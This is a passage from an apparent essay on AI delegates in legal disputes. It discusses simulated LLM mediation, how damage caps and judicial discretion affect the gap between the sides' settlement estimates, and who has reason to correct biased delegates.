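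Mediation deals with disputes that have not yet settled. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, a model acting as mediator established the facts and proposed a solution. The parties, also played by models, then discussed it for up to five rounds. The mediation succeeded only if every party accepted the final proposal. When all the parties tried to compromise, 99% of mediations succeeded, compared with 82% in the default setup.

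The success rate also depended on how the case description presented the dispute. It fell to 36% when the researchers rewrote the description to emphasize somebody's misconduct, and was 68% when they emphasized outside causes, such as a natural disaster. This suggests that a principal who fills a brief with accusations may make a settlement less likely. But all the parties in the simulation read the same description, so the result doesn't show what happens when each delegate has its own one-sided brief. The main comparisons also always include a mediator, so they can't show how many disputes would have settled without one.

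A success rate doesn't show whether a mediator has corrected anyone's judgment or only worn people down. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed measure, the average change in the parties' attitudes on a four-step scale. The same average would be misleading for private estimates, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If mediation moved the plaintiff's estimate from 56 to 50 and the defendant's from 44 to 50, the average change would be zero, although the prediction gap had closed. Researchers should measure that gap before and after the mediation.

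### Rules that narrow or widen disagreement

Courts and legislatures can also affect the gap between the two sides' estimates without correcting anyone's bias. Babcock and Pogarsky (1999), in *Damage Caps and Settlement*, studied legal limits on awards, which at least 30 American states had introduced since 1970. Landeo describes their mock lawsuit, in which a pedestrian who had fallen through a street vent sought $1 million for pain and suffering. A $250,000 cap narrowed the gap between the two sides' predictions and led to more settlements.

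One reason is that a cap on damages can remove the disagreement between the two sides. If the plaintiff expects $900,000 and the defendant expects $600,000, they disagree by $300,000. With a cap of $250,000, both expect $250,000.

A high cap had the opposite effect. In *Damage Caps, Motivated Anchoring, and Bargaining Impasse*, Pogarsky and Babcock (2001) gave 462 students a version with less serious injuries, in which the judge's award was $325,000. A $1 million cap widened the disagreement and reduced settlements. The researchers concluded that plaintiffs had used the cap as a reference point and raised their estimates towards it.

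Contracts often cap liability too, so a delegate's brief may well include a cap. A developer could run the same dispute with and without a very high cap to see whether it raises the estimate made by the plaintiff's delegate. Low caps leave badly injured people with less money, which settlement rates don't reflect. In a theoretical model that Landeo built with two colleagues, caps could also lead companies to spend less on preventing accidents.

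The judge's freedom to choose an amount may also matter. *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement* (Andreoni and Madoff, 2007) compares a winner-take-all rule with one that lets the judge award part of the claim. Suppose 100 is at stake and each side thinks its own case has a 60% chance of being the stronger one. Under winner-take-all, the plaintiff expects to receive 60 and the defendant expects to pay 40, so their estimates differ by 20.

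The judge could instead award an amount in proportion to the strength of the plaintiff's case. If all strengths within each half of the scale are equally likely, the award averages 75 when the plaintiff has the stronger case and 25 when it has the weaker one. The plaintiff expects 55 (0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 25) and the defendant expects 45. The sides are as overconfident as before, but their expectations differ by only 10, so joint legal fees of 10 are just enough for them to settle.

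Andreoni and Madoff tested the idea with 40 pairs of students, who played a brother and sister disputing $400,000 that their mother had given the sister shortly before dying. Ten of 20 pairs settled when the judge had discretion, compared with 5 of 20 under winner-take-all. Participants were about equally overconfident under both rules.

The theory is better supported than the experimental result. The paper reports the difference as significant at the 1% level, but its test seems to count all 80 participants separately, even though both members of a pair always have the same result. If each pair is counted once, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). When the researchers accounted for how much each pair disagreed, the estimated effect was larger and, in most versions of the analysis, statistically significant.

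Final-offer arbitration leads to more settlements than ordinary arbitration, even though it also limits the decision-maker to two outcomes. Andreoni and Madoff point out that the parties choose those outcomes themselves. Each has a reason to make a moderate offer that the arbitrator might prefer, which brings the parties closer together.

### Who would want an unbiased delegate

A principal may object to supervision because a biased delegate can get a better price from a neutral opponent. Landeo's review gives this objection some support, describing models in which bias commits one side, the one answering a final offer, to a tough position. In the model Landeo built with colleagues, the plaintiff makes the demand, the defendant answers it, and only the defendant can benefit from being biased.

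The objection is a reason to bargain hard, but not for principals to let a delegate mislead them. A plaintiff with an accurate estimate can still give the delegate a firm limit. However, asking for approval at an impasse makes that limit less convincing, because a defendant who knows that the software will alert the plaintiff to any offer above 45 can offer 46, call it final and wait. A plaintiff who wants the limit to be believed may have to give up that last review, but can still get the blind estimate before setting the limit.

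Insurers and other large companies have the clearest reason to adopt these checks, because they pay for every needless trial and handle enough cases to compare their delegates' estimates with the actual awards. Someone who uses a delegate once will probably never find out that it was biased. People also tend to prefer advice that agrees with them, so a developer that sells to individuals may gain little by correcting the bias. Lawyers who use delegates have a professional reason to check them, because they still owe their clients candid advice.

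Courts and online marketplaces can require both sides to use the checks, so that neither has to correct its own delegate while facing a biased one. For example, a court could ask each side for a blind estimate before a settlement conference. The court would save time whenever a case settled.

When two companies sign a contract, they could also agree on the checks and on an arbitrator who can award part of a claim. Neither knows then whether it will be the plaintiff or the defendant in a later dispute, so neither can expect to gain from rules that favour one side.
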